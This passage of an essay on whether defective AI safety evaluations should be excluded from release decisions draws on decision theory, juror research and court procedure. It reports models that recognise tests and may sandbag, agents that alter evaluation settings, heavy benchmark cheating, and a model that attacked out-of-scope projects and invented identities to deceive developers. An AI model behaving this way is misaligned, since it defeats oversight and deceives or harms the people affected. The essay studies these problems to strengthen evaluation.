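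Because Apollo had three days for the whole assessment and the rate of awareness was high, it concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment (how far its behaviour matches what its developers intend).

OpenAI wrote in the system card that when a model reasons during a test about how it will be graded, evaluators can treat that test much like one with leaked questions. But OpenAI also cited its alignment tests as a reason for confidence in releasing Astra.

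If a model's awareness that it is being tested always barred a reassuring result, there would soon be no behaviour tests left to admit. OpenAI found more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Zvi, and Anthropic saw the same trend in its own latest models. A strict bar could then stop every release or none, depending on who carried the burden of proof.

Testers can sometimes estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested affects a result. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents and had both Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol redo the last step of each. It found 34 serious problems with Astra, 53% fewer than the 73 it found with Sol. After OpenAI removed every case in which either model voiced a suspicion that it was being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer problems, so voiced awareness does not explain the improvement.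 This method would miss cases in which a model noticed the test without saying so.

To study Claude Sonnet 4.5's unspoken awareness of being tested, Anthropic researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that seemed to represent fake or suspicious situations. The model misbehaved more in some cases but still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. Awareness therefore accounted for part of the improvement over those models, and executives could reasonably rely on the rest.

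Capability tests have a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for this by letting it learn that a high score might block its deployment. The model still answered almost everything correctly, but in 52% of those samples it showed clear signs of recognising an alignment test, which may be why it passed.

Transformer reported that OpenAI conceded it would probably not catch Astra if the model sandbagged covertly. Suspicion of sandbagging arose again with GPT-6.2 Astra, whose scores on some of OpenAI's biology tests fell slightly while an outside tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Zvi's best guess is that the model recognized the tests and held back. Different questions or better elicitation could explain the gap just as well, and a gatekeeper should not exclude a score on suspicion alone.

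A result suggesting that a model behaves safely should be excluded if the model often recognises that it is being tested and the testers have not estimated how this affects its behaviour. If they have an estimate like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, the result should be admitted but given less weight.

### Interference by the model

Some models find the answer key, exploit a flaw in the scoring or change the conditions of the test. OpenAI reported that some of its agents altered evaluation settings in July 2026.

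METR ran into a milder form with GPT-5.6 Sol. It was trying to measure the model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, gives the three answers that METR got:

- about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule
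- 71 hours if METR discards the runs with cheating, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

METR lost data from some of its most informative tasks by discarding the runs, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust, but still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. A gatekeeper could exclude the time horizon and still admit that conclusion if METR had other grounds for it.

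Some measurements remain usable despite interference. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, which fell to about 6 after human reviewers disqualified the successes that came from cheating. The gatekeeper can admit an adjusted figure like this if the reviewers explain which runs they disqualified and why. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on the rule for handling cheating, so it mostly reflected the choice of rule.

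If a model could access an evaluation's settings or grading code, adjusting the score isn't enough, because the logs may be wrong too. The body that decides which evaluations count should exclude the score unless the evaluators can reconstruct it from records the model could not alter. OpenAI's list of threats from GPT-6.2 Astra includes a model that alters evaluation code or results.

When a model cheats on an evaluation, the record should always include the cheating. This is direct evidence of how the model behaves, even though it is a poor measure of what the model can do.

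### Selective or incomplete reporting

A sound test can still mislead if the report leaves out other runs, other versions or the method. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) describe reports that gave results only for models with safeguards, which can make the underlying model look less dangerous than it is. They also mention companies that tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks.

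Repeated testing makes a result much less informative when the developer reports only the best run. If a test clears 95% of harmless models and 30% of dangerous ones, a pass on a single run is about 3.2 times as likely from a harmless model. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the most reassuring result, a dangerous model has an 83% chance of passing at least once, assuming the runs are independent, and a harmless model is almost certain to. The reported pass is then only 1.2 times as likely from a harmless model, and readers couldn't tell this from the report.

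Using outside evaluators doesn't fully solve the problem if the developer controls what they publish. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account of GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. The account was unflattering, but a right of approval could still let a developer remove an unwelcome finding.

The gatekeeper should hold a result back until the developer discloses every run of the test and every version tested, and exclude it if the developer refuses. Disclosure is usually easy because the developer already has this information. Smaller gaps, such as a thin description of the human graders, only lower the result's weight.

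### Could reporting standards serve as admission rules?

STREAM is a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests. Its developers consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Among other things, a report should state:

- which danger the test concerns, and what score would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern
- the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test and the elicitation methods
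- the number of questions and runs, the method of scoring and the uncertainty in the result
- how humans did on the same test, or why a comparison with humans was not feasible
- what findings would prove the report's conclusions wrong.

Developers may withhold dangerous details from the public if they show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include its statement in the report.

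Several of these items would make good admission rules. For example, nobody can check for a mismatch without the model version, or for selective reporting without the number of runs. Other items would not make good rules. STREAM also calls for predictions about how soon future models will do better, but a missing forecast is no reason to ignore a test.

McCaslin and colleagues note that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not of the tests. A gatekeeper can use STREAM to identify reports that are too thin to judge, but a report that meets the standard may still describe a worthless test. For example, a developer could ask a model ten easy questions in plain words and meet the standard by describing this in full detail.

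AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, covers the conditions under which outside evaluators work. SecureBio, which helped write it, asks developers for a version of the model close to the one they will release and another without safety filters. SecureBio refuses funding that depends on the results. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable findings, from its reports.

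The funding rules protect honesty more than accuracy. A developer's own staff can run a sound test, and an independent tester can make mistakes, so a breach of these rules should normally lower a result's weight rather than disqualify it. Insufficient access is a different problem, because a tester who never had a version of the model without filters can't show what it would do without them. When its access is insufficient, SecureBio says so in its report and leaves readers to decide what the result is worth. An admission rule would instead exclude any claim that the access could not support.

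The UK AI Security Institute's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* comes closest to a working admission rule. People who build evaluations under it must supply logs showing that a human or a leading model can complete at least one sample, or one in each category if the test has several. They must also run the test on a leading model and check the logs for technical failures. These checks would catch a test that nobody can pass, but might well miss one like SWE-Bench Pro, where about 30% of the tasks do not work.

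OpenAI's playbook recommends that evaluators check for cheating, refusals, leaked questions, broken tasks and sandbagging, and report how any confirmed cases affected the score. A gatekeeper could require evidence of each check. But OpenAI wrote the list with tests of its own models in mind, and the playbook explicitly leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misaligned behaviour, where a model's awareness that it is being tested does the most harm.

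### When the same defect voids one result and spares another

Light testing made a low score on the biology test almost useless as evidence, but it would have weakened a high score much less. On the same invented figures, 5% of harmless models and 20% of dangerous ones would score high. A high score is four times as likely from a dangerous model, so executives who began 50% confident that the model was harmless should drop to 20% after seeing one.

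A defect in an evaluation should count against any result it could have caused, including a warning, but not against a result that appeared in spite of it. Developers would rightly object that exempting warnings rewards anyone who runs enough bad tests to produce a false alarm.

| Defect | Likely effect | Result that keeps its force |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation or sandbagging | Ability looks too low | High score (warning) |
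| Tests that reject correct answers | Ability looks too low | High score (warning) |
| Leaked questions | Ability looks too high | Low score (reassuring) |
| Cheating counted as success | Ability looks too high | Low score (reassuring) |
| Model behaves well because it suspects a test | Misbehaviour looks too rare | Misbehaviour (warning) |
| Model behaves carelessly because it thinks nothing is real | Misbehaviour looks too common | Good behaviour (reassuring) |

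Leaked questions usually make an evaluation result less trustworthy, but they can strengthen a failing result. If a model has seen the answers to a virology test and still fails it, the failure is more reassuring than if the model hadn't seen them.

Evaluation awareness is a harder case because it can bias a result in either direction. The AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, though the model could not reach any real system. In some runs, it targeted open-source projects that were not part of the exercise, wrote malicious code for them and invented identities to deceive their developers. It took actions like these in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out internet access.

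Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. The institute acknowledged that if Astra attacks only when it correctly judges that the targets are fake, the result is notably weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world. The result would otherwise seem to be a valid warning whatever the test's defects, since a model that suspects a test should behave as well as it can.

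In another invented example, a "playful" model, which attacks fake targets but never real ones, might produce some attacks in a series like this 90% of the time, and a dangerous model 99% of the time. The attacks would then be only 1.1 times as likely from the dangerous model, so the warning would be about as weak as the low score on the biology test.

However, a model that attacks whenever it believes a target is fake is safe only if that belief is reliable. In earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated and then went outside the limits of their task. A gatekeeper should therefore admit the institute's result with a note on the model's suspicions, and the executives should give it less weight than its alarming details suggest. The institute was running follow-up experiments to measure how much those suspicions affect Astra's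 behavior. If the experiments showed that Astra can almost always tell fake targets from real ones, the case for excluding the result as evidence about real attacks would be much stronger.

### Recording an excluded test as "not measured"

When a gatekeeper excludes a test, the file must still show that the question is open. For example, a developer might test for five dangers and pass four, while the gatekeeper excludes the fifth test because its questions had leaked. A summary that reads "passed all valid tests" would be true, but it would hide that there is no valid result for the fifth danger. If the summary read "four passed, one not measured", the executives would know what to ask about.

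Zeloni and colleagues designed AGO to help companies decide whether to release a new version of a chatbot that answers from their documents. It gives each test case one of four outcomes: promote, manual review, block or not evaluable. Missing evidence can never lead to "promote", and if even one case is not evaluable, the whole version needs at least a human review. The same reasoning applies to frontier models, though the stakes there are far higher.

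An excluded test should count as neither a pass nor a failure. AGO, for example, doesn't record a grader's malformed output as a zero, because a reader could not tell that zero from a real score of zero.

The label given to an excluded test also affects how carefully developers test. If an excluded test counted as a pass, a developer that feared a bad result would have an incentive to run the test badly, with an old version, leaked questions or only two days of effort. If the test were labelled "not measured", the developer would still have to answer the question. The entry should state why the gatekeeper excluded the test and what new evidence would settle the question.

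## Whether to keep evidence from the decision-maker

Excluding a defective result helps only if the executives would decide worse after seeing it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who uses free evidence correctly can expect to decide at least as well with it as without it. The theorem is the best argument against having any gatekeeper, because a person who understands how weak a result is can give it little or no weight.

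### Good's theorem in numbers

Suppose executives think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. Releasing a safe model is worth 1, releasing a dangerous one is worth −20, and holding the model back is worth 0. With no test, release has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so they hold the model back. With these values, they should release only if the chance of danger is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%.

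Now suppose they can use a free test that is right 80% of the time, whether the model is safe or dangerous. The table splits the expected value of each choice by test result.

| Choice | If the result is reassuring | If the result is a warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.72 − 0.40 = 0.32 | 0.18 − 1.60 = −1.42 | −1.10 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice for each result | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |

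Without the test, the executives have to choose one row for both columns, and the best they can get is 0. With the test they can choose the better entry in each column and get 0.32. Good's proof generalises this. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, gives the key step as

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k)

where f(j,k) is the table entry for choice j and result k. The best entries in each column always add up to at least as much as the best single row. The two sides are equal when the same choice is best whatever the test finds, and then the test is useless but harmless.

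Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked in 1957 why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. He was not the first to give an answer. Torsell finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had left a similar proof in an unpublished note. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) later extended the result to evidence that the reasoner is unsure about.

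Good also applied his theorem to evidence a person already has on file. Looking something up is a kind of observation, so a rational person should do it if it takes no time or money. On this view, executives should read the whole release file, including the tests whose questions had leaked.

### When the reader trusts a worthless test

Suppose the test is really a coin toss, but the executives believe it is 80% accurate. They release the model after every reassuring result, which half of safe models and half of dangerous models get. This policy is worth 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.55, so they would have been better off with no test.

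The theorem still holds, because it concerns what people should expect given their own beliefs. The executives expect 0.32, but they are wrong about the test. If its true accuracy is *a*, their policy is worth 2.9*a* − 2, which is positive only when *a* is above about 69%. They can therefore overrate a test by ten percentage points and still gain a little from it, but a larger error does harm.

*Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, lists the assumptions behind Good's theorem. Good assumed that the reasoner chooses whatever has the highest expected value and updates beliefs by the standard rule of probability. He also assumed that looking at the evidence has no downside in itself and doesn't change the facts on which success depends. Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even for someone who reasons this way, if the observation is inexact.

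Ahmed and Salow give the example of an unmarked clock with one hand and 60 possible positions. If the hand is at 53, a person who glances at it can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so the glance makes "even" look more likely when the number is odd. In the same way, it makes "odd" look more likely when the number is even. Two bets are on sale at 60 cents each, one paying $1 on odd and the other $1 on even. Someone who doesn't look will buy neither, while someone who looks will always buy the losing one. Ahmed and Salow accept that the example depends on a disputed account of what a person learns from a glance.

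Earlier work traces failures of the theorem to more ordinary faults, such as wishful thinking and taking a signal at face value. These faults matter more for release decisions. An executive who sees "passed" and doesn't ask how many times the developer ran the test is taking a signal at face value.

### The case for free proof

Under "free proof", whoever decides the facts may consider all relevant evidence and give each item the weight it deserves. According to *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials* (Lester, Persico and Visschers, 2012), the philosopher Jeremy Bentham spent much of an 1827 treatise attacking the exclusion of evidence. The economist Gordon Tullock later complained that a fact-finder who ignores valid evidence will automatically make some mistakes. The legal scholar Mirjan Damaška observed that rules rejecting informative evidence for the sake of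 accuracy are typical only of common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States. Courts in continental Europe mostly have no such rules.

In forensic science, Taroni similarly argues that considering all the available information, subject to its cost, raises the expected value of a decision and lowers the expected error.

Free proof has practical advantages for AI releases too. Most known defects in evaluations weaken a result without making it worthless, so a gatekeeper who readily excludes results will discard useful information. Executives who have seen all the evidence also can't blame a bad release on someone withholding a warning.

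Free proof can be justified even if executives are imperfect reasoners, as long as the mistakes they make when they see bad evidence do less harm than the mistakes gatekeepers would make by removing good evidence.

### The argument for a separate gatekeeper

The opposing argument has four premises:

1. Weighers misjudge weak evidence, or can't put it out of mind when they should.
2. Someone else can judge better whether the evidence is sound.
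3. Wrongful exclusions lose less than correct exclusions save.
4. The gatekeeper must be a different body, because evidence influences anyone who sees it.

All four are necessary. If weighers handled weak evidence well, Good's theorem would apply and exclusion could only do harm. If people could forget the evidence they excluded, executives could act as their own gatekeepers.

### Can people disregard what they have seen?

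Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested 265 sitting American judges at five training conferences. The judges read short invented cases and ruled on them. For each case, one group saw only the admissible facts, and another also saw information they were legally required to ignore. In several cases, the judges first ruled on whether that information was admissible. For those cases, the last column below includes only judges who excluded it.

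| Information to ignore | Ruling | Judges who had not seen it | Judges who had seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Plaintiff's demand for $10 million in settlement talks | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's taped conversation with his lawyer | Decided for plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Sexual history of the alleged victim | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
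| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Admissions prosecutors had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |

The difference for the fraud convictions was only marginally significant, and the sentencing comparison involved just 25 judges, but the other differences are large. Excluding the tape seems to have changed very little. Of the 24 judges who excluded it, 7 decided for the plaintiff, compared with 3 of the 12 judges who ruled that the other side could use it.

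These were questionnaires about invented cases, and a judge in a real trial has more facts to consider and more reason to be careful. A bigger problem for the argument is that much of the forbidden information was true and useful. On the tape, the plaintiff admitted that he had never asked for the film credit he was suing over. A judge who used that admission broke the rules but probably reached the right answer. A gatekeeper for safety evaluations would remove results because they mislead, and most of these cases don't test whether people can ignore misleading information.

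The settlement demands are a closer parallel to benchmark scores. People estimating a number tend to start from any figure they have just heard and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Wistrich and colleagues mention an experiment in which people who were asked whether the average temperature in San Francisco was above 558°F then gave higher estimates of the real temperature, although nobody could have thought the figure was informative. A benchmark score could plausibly affect executives in the same way, even after they learn that the test was broken.

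Mock jurors also struggle to disregard evidence. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay et al., 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts slightly but consistently toward the side it favored, and a judge's instruction to ignore it did not remove the effect.

The reason for the exclusion seems to matter, though. Steblay and colleagues found that jurors may comply better when the judge explains the ruling. Wistrich and colleagues describe an experiment in which mock jurors used evidence that a judge had excluded to protect the defendant's rights, but disregarded the same evidence when the judge called it unreliable. In their review of the research, doubting the information's credibility was the most important condition for ignoring it.

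A gatekeeper would exclude a safety evaluation because it was unreliable, and executives who hear that a test was unsound, and why, might discount it quite well. This is the best objection to the claim that weighers can't cope with weak evidence. Executives would probably find it easier to discount a dull result, such as a score on a biology quiz, than a report that a model broke out of its sandbox. In two experiments by Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009), mock jurors ignored neutral inadmissible evidence but not unusual evidence.

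The reply is that somebody has to find a defect before anyone can explain it. Executives who don't know that a developer reported the best of five runs have no reason to discount a passing result. That is a good reason to have experts review the evidence, but a weaker reason to let them hide the result from the executives.

### Who can judge whether a test is sound?

Specialists have an advantage in reviewing tests. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each suspect problem in its coding benchmark, and no executive could review every test in a release file that closely.

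But executives can get that advice without giving anyone the power to exclude evidence. A gatekeeper also can't tell from expertise alone what a test is worth in combination with the other evidence. Two independent tests of the model from the worked example might each be 70% accurate. Either one alone would be worth only 0.03 to the executives, but the pair would be worth 0.26 if they ran both and released only when both were reassuring. A gatekeeper who required 75% accuracy would exclude both tests, and the executives would lose that value. Justice Stevens had a similar complaint in *Joiner*, where the trial judge rejected the studies one at a time.

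A gatekeeper could answer this objection by ruling on related tests as a group. Specialists may also be better than executives at spotting that two tests share a flaw, in which case the second adds much less than calculated.

### What a wrongful exclusion costs

In the worked example, excluding the coin toss saves 0.55 and excluding the sound test loses 0.32. A gatekeeper who couldn't tell the two kinds of test apart and excluded everything would still do more good than harm if more than 37% of the tests were worthless.

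A gatekeeper with some skill can help when only a minority of tests are uninformative. Suppose 20% of tests are no more informative than a coin toss, but executives believe they are sound. If the gatekeeper excludes 80% of these tests and wrongly excludes 10% of the sound ones, the average value of a test rises from 0.15 to 0.21. A gatekeeper who made no mistakes would raise it to 0.26.

The result changes if the executives would release the model without the test. Suppose they put the chance of danger at 3%. Releasing it without any test is then worth 0.37, and a sound test raises that to 0.66 because a warning would stop the release. Excluding a sound test therefore loses 0.29, while excluding one that is no better than a coin toss gains only 0.19. Excluding every test would now help only if more than 61% of them were worthless. Most of the loss comes from dangerous models that are released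 because the executives never saw the warning.

| Executives' starting estimate of danger | Choice without a test | Lost by excluding a sound test | Saved by excluding a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hold back | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 3% | Release | 0.29 | 0.19 |

A defender of gatekeeping can answer that excluding a test need not leave a permanent gap in the evidence. If the file records the danger as "not measured" and the developer has to test again before release, a wrongful exclusion only delays the warning. This argument is persuasive when a new test takes a few days, but when it takes months, executives will be under pressure to go ahead without it.

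All these figures are based on the assumption that executives take every admitted test at face value. The more sceptical executives already are, the less a gatekeeper can help them.

### Does the gatekeeper have to be someone else?

Damaška pointed out that judges who sit without a jury inevitably see the evidence they exclude. Several judges in the experiment evidently recognized this problem, writing on the questionnaire about the tape that they would step aside from the case. One added and ticked a box marked "recuse self".

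Separation works only if the gatekeeper sees the evidence first. Developers run many of their own evaluations, and a striking result can reach the executives within hours. If a separate body later excludes that result, it is in effect telling the executives to disregard what they have already seen, an instruction that worked poorly with jurors. A company could send results to the gatekeeper before anyone else, but this is easier to arrange with outside testers than with engineers who work alongside the executives.

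A different person is enough to solve this problem. Whether that person must also work for a different organisation depends on who pays and supervises them, and the experiments on memory and attention don't test that.

Another question is whether knowing the result would sway the gatekeeper, and Wistrich and colleagues found some encouraging evidence on this. In one scenario, a police officer smelled what he took to be burnt methamphetamine in a parked car. One group of judges decided whether to grant a warrant to search the trunk. The other group learned that the officer had already searched it and found ten pounds of the drug and a gun used in a murder, and decided whether he had had sufficient grounds for the search. In the first group, 23.9% of judges found sufficient grounds, and in the second, 27.7% did. The difference was not statistically significant.

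The judges also seem to have disregarded a confession that the police obtained after the suspect had asked for a lawyer. In *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations*, Bauer (2011) reports that 20.7% of judges who knew of the confession convicted, compared with 17.7% of those who didn't.

So people who rule on how someone obtained evidence may be able to set aside what it shows. But the search experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, because it had only about a 57% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points.

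### Exclusion can direct attention

Good's theorem assumes that reading evidence takes no effort. Lester and colleagues show that, because it does take effort, excluding some evidence can help even when jurors reason perfectly.

In the paper's example, a juror has to decide whether a car was going faster than 50 miles per hour. Any speed from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The juror loses 100 points for a wrong verdict and also loses points for the effort of examining evidence. One piece of evidence is easy to understand. Examining it uses 5 points and reveals whether the speed was below 20. Examining the other uses 35 points and reveals whether the speed was between 10 and 50.

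| Evidence the juror studies | Chance of a wrong verdict | Juror's total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50 |
| Easy evidence only | 30% | 35 |
| Hard evidence only | 10% | 45 |
| Both | 0% | 40 |

Weighing effort against the risk of error, the juror studies only the easy evidence and gets the verdict wrong 30% of the time. If the judge excludes that evidence, the juror's best option is to study the hard evidence, and the error rate falls to 10%. The judge excludes the easy evidence, which is accurate and relevant, only because the juror would otherwise study nothing else.

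Executives with a page of benchmark scores and a 200-page red-teaming report may behave like this juror. But the example gives little support to fixed admission rules. Lester and colleagues show that the right evidence to exclude depends on what else is in the file, and that a more capable jury may sometimes need more excluded. Exclusion can't help if every item makes the others more useful and items don't get harder to read as the juror reads more. They conclude that judges need broad discretion. They also assume that the judge wants only an accurate verdict, which may not be true of a gatekeeper whose employer wants to launch soon.

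### How admission rules change what developers test

Developers choose their tests partly based on who will see the results. Suppose the developer of the earlier model, which has a 10% chance of being dangerous, can choose between a light test and a thorough one. As in the biology example, harmless models pass either test 95% of the time. Dangerous models pass the light test 80% of the time and the thorough one 10% of the time.

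If executives release after any pass, the light test gives the developer a 93.5% chance of release and the thorough test 86.5%. The light test is also cheaper, so a developer that mainly wants to launch will choose it. Release after a light pass is worth −0.75 on average, compared with 0.66 after a thorough pass. A gatekeeper who excludes light tests therefore changes which test the developer runs, because the developer can now release the model only after a thorough pass.

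Skilled executives could get the developer to run the thorough test without excluding any evidence. After a model passes the light test, the chance that it is dangerous is still 8.6%, well above the 4.8% maximum at which release makes sense. If the developer knows that executives will hold the model back at that point, it has to run the thorough test. The case for exclusion again depends on executives giving weak evidence too much weight.

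Theoretical work on disclosure suggests that test design deserves as much attention as test results. In Shishkin's (2023) model, a party looking for evidence it can disclose chooses a pass/fail test, which reveals only whether quality is above or below a threshold. The threshold changes with the reliability of the evidence, in a way that depends on whether the party gathers it openly or in secret. Requiring developers to announce their tests in advance might therefore change which tests they run, as well as which results they report.

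Bull and Watson (2017), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, add that the choice to disclose evidence also conveys information. A developer that hands over a result reveals the score and perhaps something about what it privately knows. In the published version, they find that evidence may mislead when the disclosing party's private knowledge is strong compared with the evidence at face value, which can justify excluding some relevant evidence. Developers usually know far more about their models than any single score reveals.

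Strict admission rules can also discourage outside testers more than large developers. In *Information Gatekeepers*, Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey studied two opponents who each pay to gather public information. When the cost rose for one side, that side gathered less and its rival gathered more, and people in a laboratory behaved much as the theory predicted. The study didn't examine exclusion, but an admission rule that demands more runs and better records also raises costs. A large developer can absorb those costs, but an outside tester with four days of access may have to give up, and the decision-maker would then see fewer of the results most likely to embarrass the developer.

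### Excluding a result or grading it

A specialist could pass on every result with a quality grade and a short explanation, instead of excluding the weak ones. If executives always ignored results with the lowest grade, this would have the same effect as excluding them. The two approaches differ when executives ignore the grade, or when they can do something useful with a weak result.

Grading keeps the two 70% tests that a strict gatekeeper would discard. It also makes a specialist's mistake easier to correct, since an executive who sees a warning marked "poor" can still ask for a second opinion. Jury research lends some support to grading. People seem better able to discount evidence when they are told why they should, and more so when the reason is doubt about its reliability than when it is a legal objection.

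Simply ruling that evidence is "admitted" can also mislead. Steblay and colleagues found that when lawyers contested evidence and the judge admitted it, the dispute drew attention to the evidence, which had a significant effect on verdicts. An evaluation that a gatekeeper challenges and then admits might likewise look stronger than it is. By grading evaluations, the gatekeeper can let executives know when a result was barely good enough.

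Excluding weak evidence works better than grading it when executives are rushed or eager to launch. They can still anchor on a reassuring number despite its low grade, or read the easy page and skip the long report. Developers who expect executives to overlook the grade also have less reason to run a better test.

In the worked example, believing a worthless reassuring result can lead to a dangerous release, a loss of 20, while believing a worthless warning can at most hold back a safe model, a loss of 1. A gatekeeper could therefore exclude reassuring results with disqualifying defects but pass on flawed warnings with a low grade and the reason for it. Developers would bear the burden of more false alarms, but could reduce it by paying for a sound repeat of the test.

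## How courts divide admitting from weighing

Many courts work without a jury, and they differ in how they handle admitting and weighing evidence. Chile and Italy give the two decisions to different professional judges. The International Criminal Court (ICC) lets one panel admit almost everything and assess it later. US administrative agencies also admit evidence freely. Many issue licences, so they are the closest legal model for an agency that would license AI models.

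| Arrangement | Who excludes | Does the weigher see what was excluded? | Who can overrule an exclusion | Recorded reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US judge and jury | Trial judge | Normally no | Appeals court, which defers to the judge | Ruling is on the record; the jury gives no reasons |
| US judge alone | The same judge | Usually yes | Appeals court | Written or spoken findings of fact in civil cases |
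| Chile | Guarantee judge | No | Appeals court, if the prosecutor appeals | Yes |
| Italy | Preliminary judge, following a list in the code | No, unless a party brings it up at trial | Trial judge, if a party objects to the file's contents | Written judgment |
| ICC | Trial judges, rarely | Yes | Appeals Chamber | Yes, for any ruling they make |
| US agency | Hearing judge | Agency head may see a summary | Agency head, then a court | Yes |

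### US trials with and without a jury

In a US jury trial, the lawyers argue out of the jury's hearing about whether disputed evidence should be admitted. If the judge excludes it, the side that offered it can put a summary of it (an "offer of proof") on the record, so that an appeals court can judge whether the exclusion mattered. Jurors don't explain their verdict, so nobody can tell from it whether they overrated a bad study. That makes it more important to keep such a study out.

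When a judge tries a case without a jury, appeals courts generally presume that the judge ignored any inadmissible evidence, although the experiments on judges give some reason to doubt this. In *United States v. Brown* (2005), a federal appeals court reasoned that judges have less need to screen evidence when only they will weigh it. Judges sitting alone therefore often let a disputed expert testify and decide afterwards how much weight to give the testimony.

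In a federal civil case, the judge must also state factual findings and legal conclusions separately. An appeals court can check whether the decision depended on a study that could not support it. Executives who both admit and weigh test results are in much the same position as this judge and could write similar findings.

### Chile's two courts

Until a reform in 2000, the same judge in Chile investigated a crime, made the accusation and decided the verdict. *La prueba ilícita ante la bifurcación del tribunal penal* (Aristegui Spikin, 2020) describes how the reform gave investigation and accusation to prosecutors and split the court in two. A single "guarantee judge" supervises the investigation and decides which evidence may go to trial. A panel of other professional judges then hears that evidence and reaches the verdict.

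In Chile, the guarantee judge excludes evidence that is manifestly irrelevant or that investigators obtained by violating fundamental rights. The code, as quoted in rulings of the country's constitutional court, requires the judge to give reasons. An order opening the trial then lists the evidence the panel will hear.

Only the prosecutor can appeal against an exclusion at this stage, and only if the judge excluded the evidence because of how investigators obtained it. The Tribunal Constitucional's *Sentencia Rol 14.597-2023* (2024) concerns a challenge to this restriction by a defendant, Hernán Barrales Domínguez. In another Tribunal Constitucional case, prosecutors argued that neither side can appeal when the judge excludes evidence as irrelevant or excessive.

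A court can have a separate gatekeeper without a lay jury, as in Chile. Aristegui Spikin draws on Damaška, who argued that the division of the court explains technical rules of evidence better than the jury does. When different people admit and weigh evidence, those who admit it can keep information from those who weigh it.

Chile's reason for hiding excluded evidence from trial judges is mostly different from the reason for excluding a bad AI evaluation. Some exclusion rules are meant to improve accuracy by removing evidence that is weak or easy to overrate. Others protect rights, such as the right not to have police search a home illegally. Aristegui Spikin argues that trial judges could deal with weak or easily overrated evidence when they weigh it, so accuracy rules aren't closely tied to a divided court. Rules that protect rights do need a divided court, because illegally seized evidence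 may be convincing and a judge who has seen it can't be expected to forget it.

If this argument is right, much of the case for Chile's division does not apply when the gatekeeper excludes a benchmark because its questions leaked. But the argument assumes that the weigher can recognise weak evidence, and executives may not be able to.

Illegal evidence sometimes gets past the guarantee judge. Chile's Supreme Court has told trial panels to give such evidence a "negative assessment", which seems to mean that they should not rely on it and should explain why. Aristegui Spikin objects that the panel already knows what the evidence shows. If the rest of the evidence points to guilt without quite proving it, that knowledge might lead the panel to convict anyway. If the defendant then asks for the verdict to be annulled, the Supreme Court can refuse on the ground that the violation made no difference,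 because the panel wrote that it had not used the evidence.

A release decision could go wrong in the same way. Executives could write that they gave a discredited score no weight, and a reviewer would find it hard to check whether that was true.

Chilean lawyers also disagree about whether evidence can be excluded only at the preparatory hearing. Rodríguez Vega (2026) argues in *Repensar la prueba ilícita* that it can also be excluded later, because the duty to reject tainted evidence comes from the constitution and continues through the trial. A violation may be discovered late, or may happen after the police collect the evidence, during storage or laboratory analysis. Defects in AI evaluations can also be discovered late, as the error in Astra's health scores was. A gatekeeper therefore needs the power to reopen a ruling, at least until the release.

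### Italy's two files

Italy tried to separate the roles by controlling which documents the trial judge saw. Under its earlier 1930 code, the judge received the whole investigation file and could base the verdict on it, even if witnesses said something different in court. Illuminati (2005) writes in *The Frustrated Turn to Adversarial Procedure in Italy* that the trial often amounted to an official reading of that file.

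A new code in 1988 created two files. The prosecutor kept the full investigation file. The judge who sent the accused to trial prepared a second, much thinner one for the trial judge, which could contain only:

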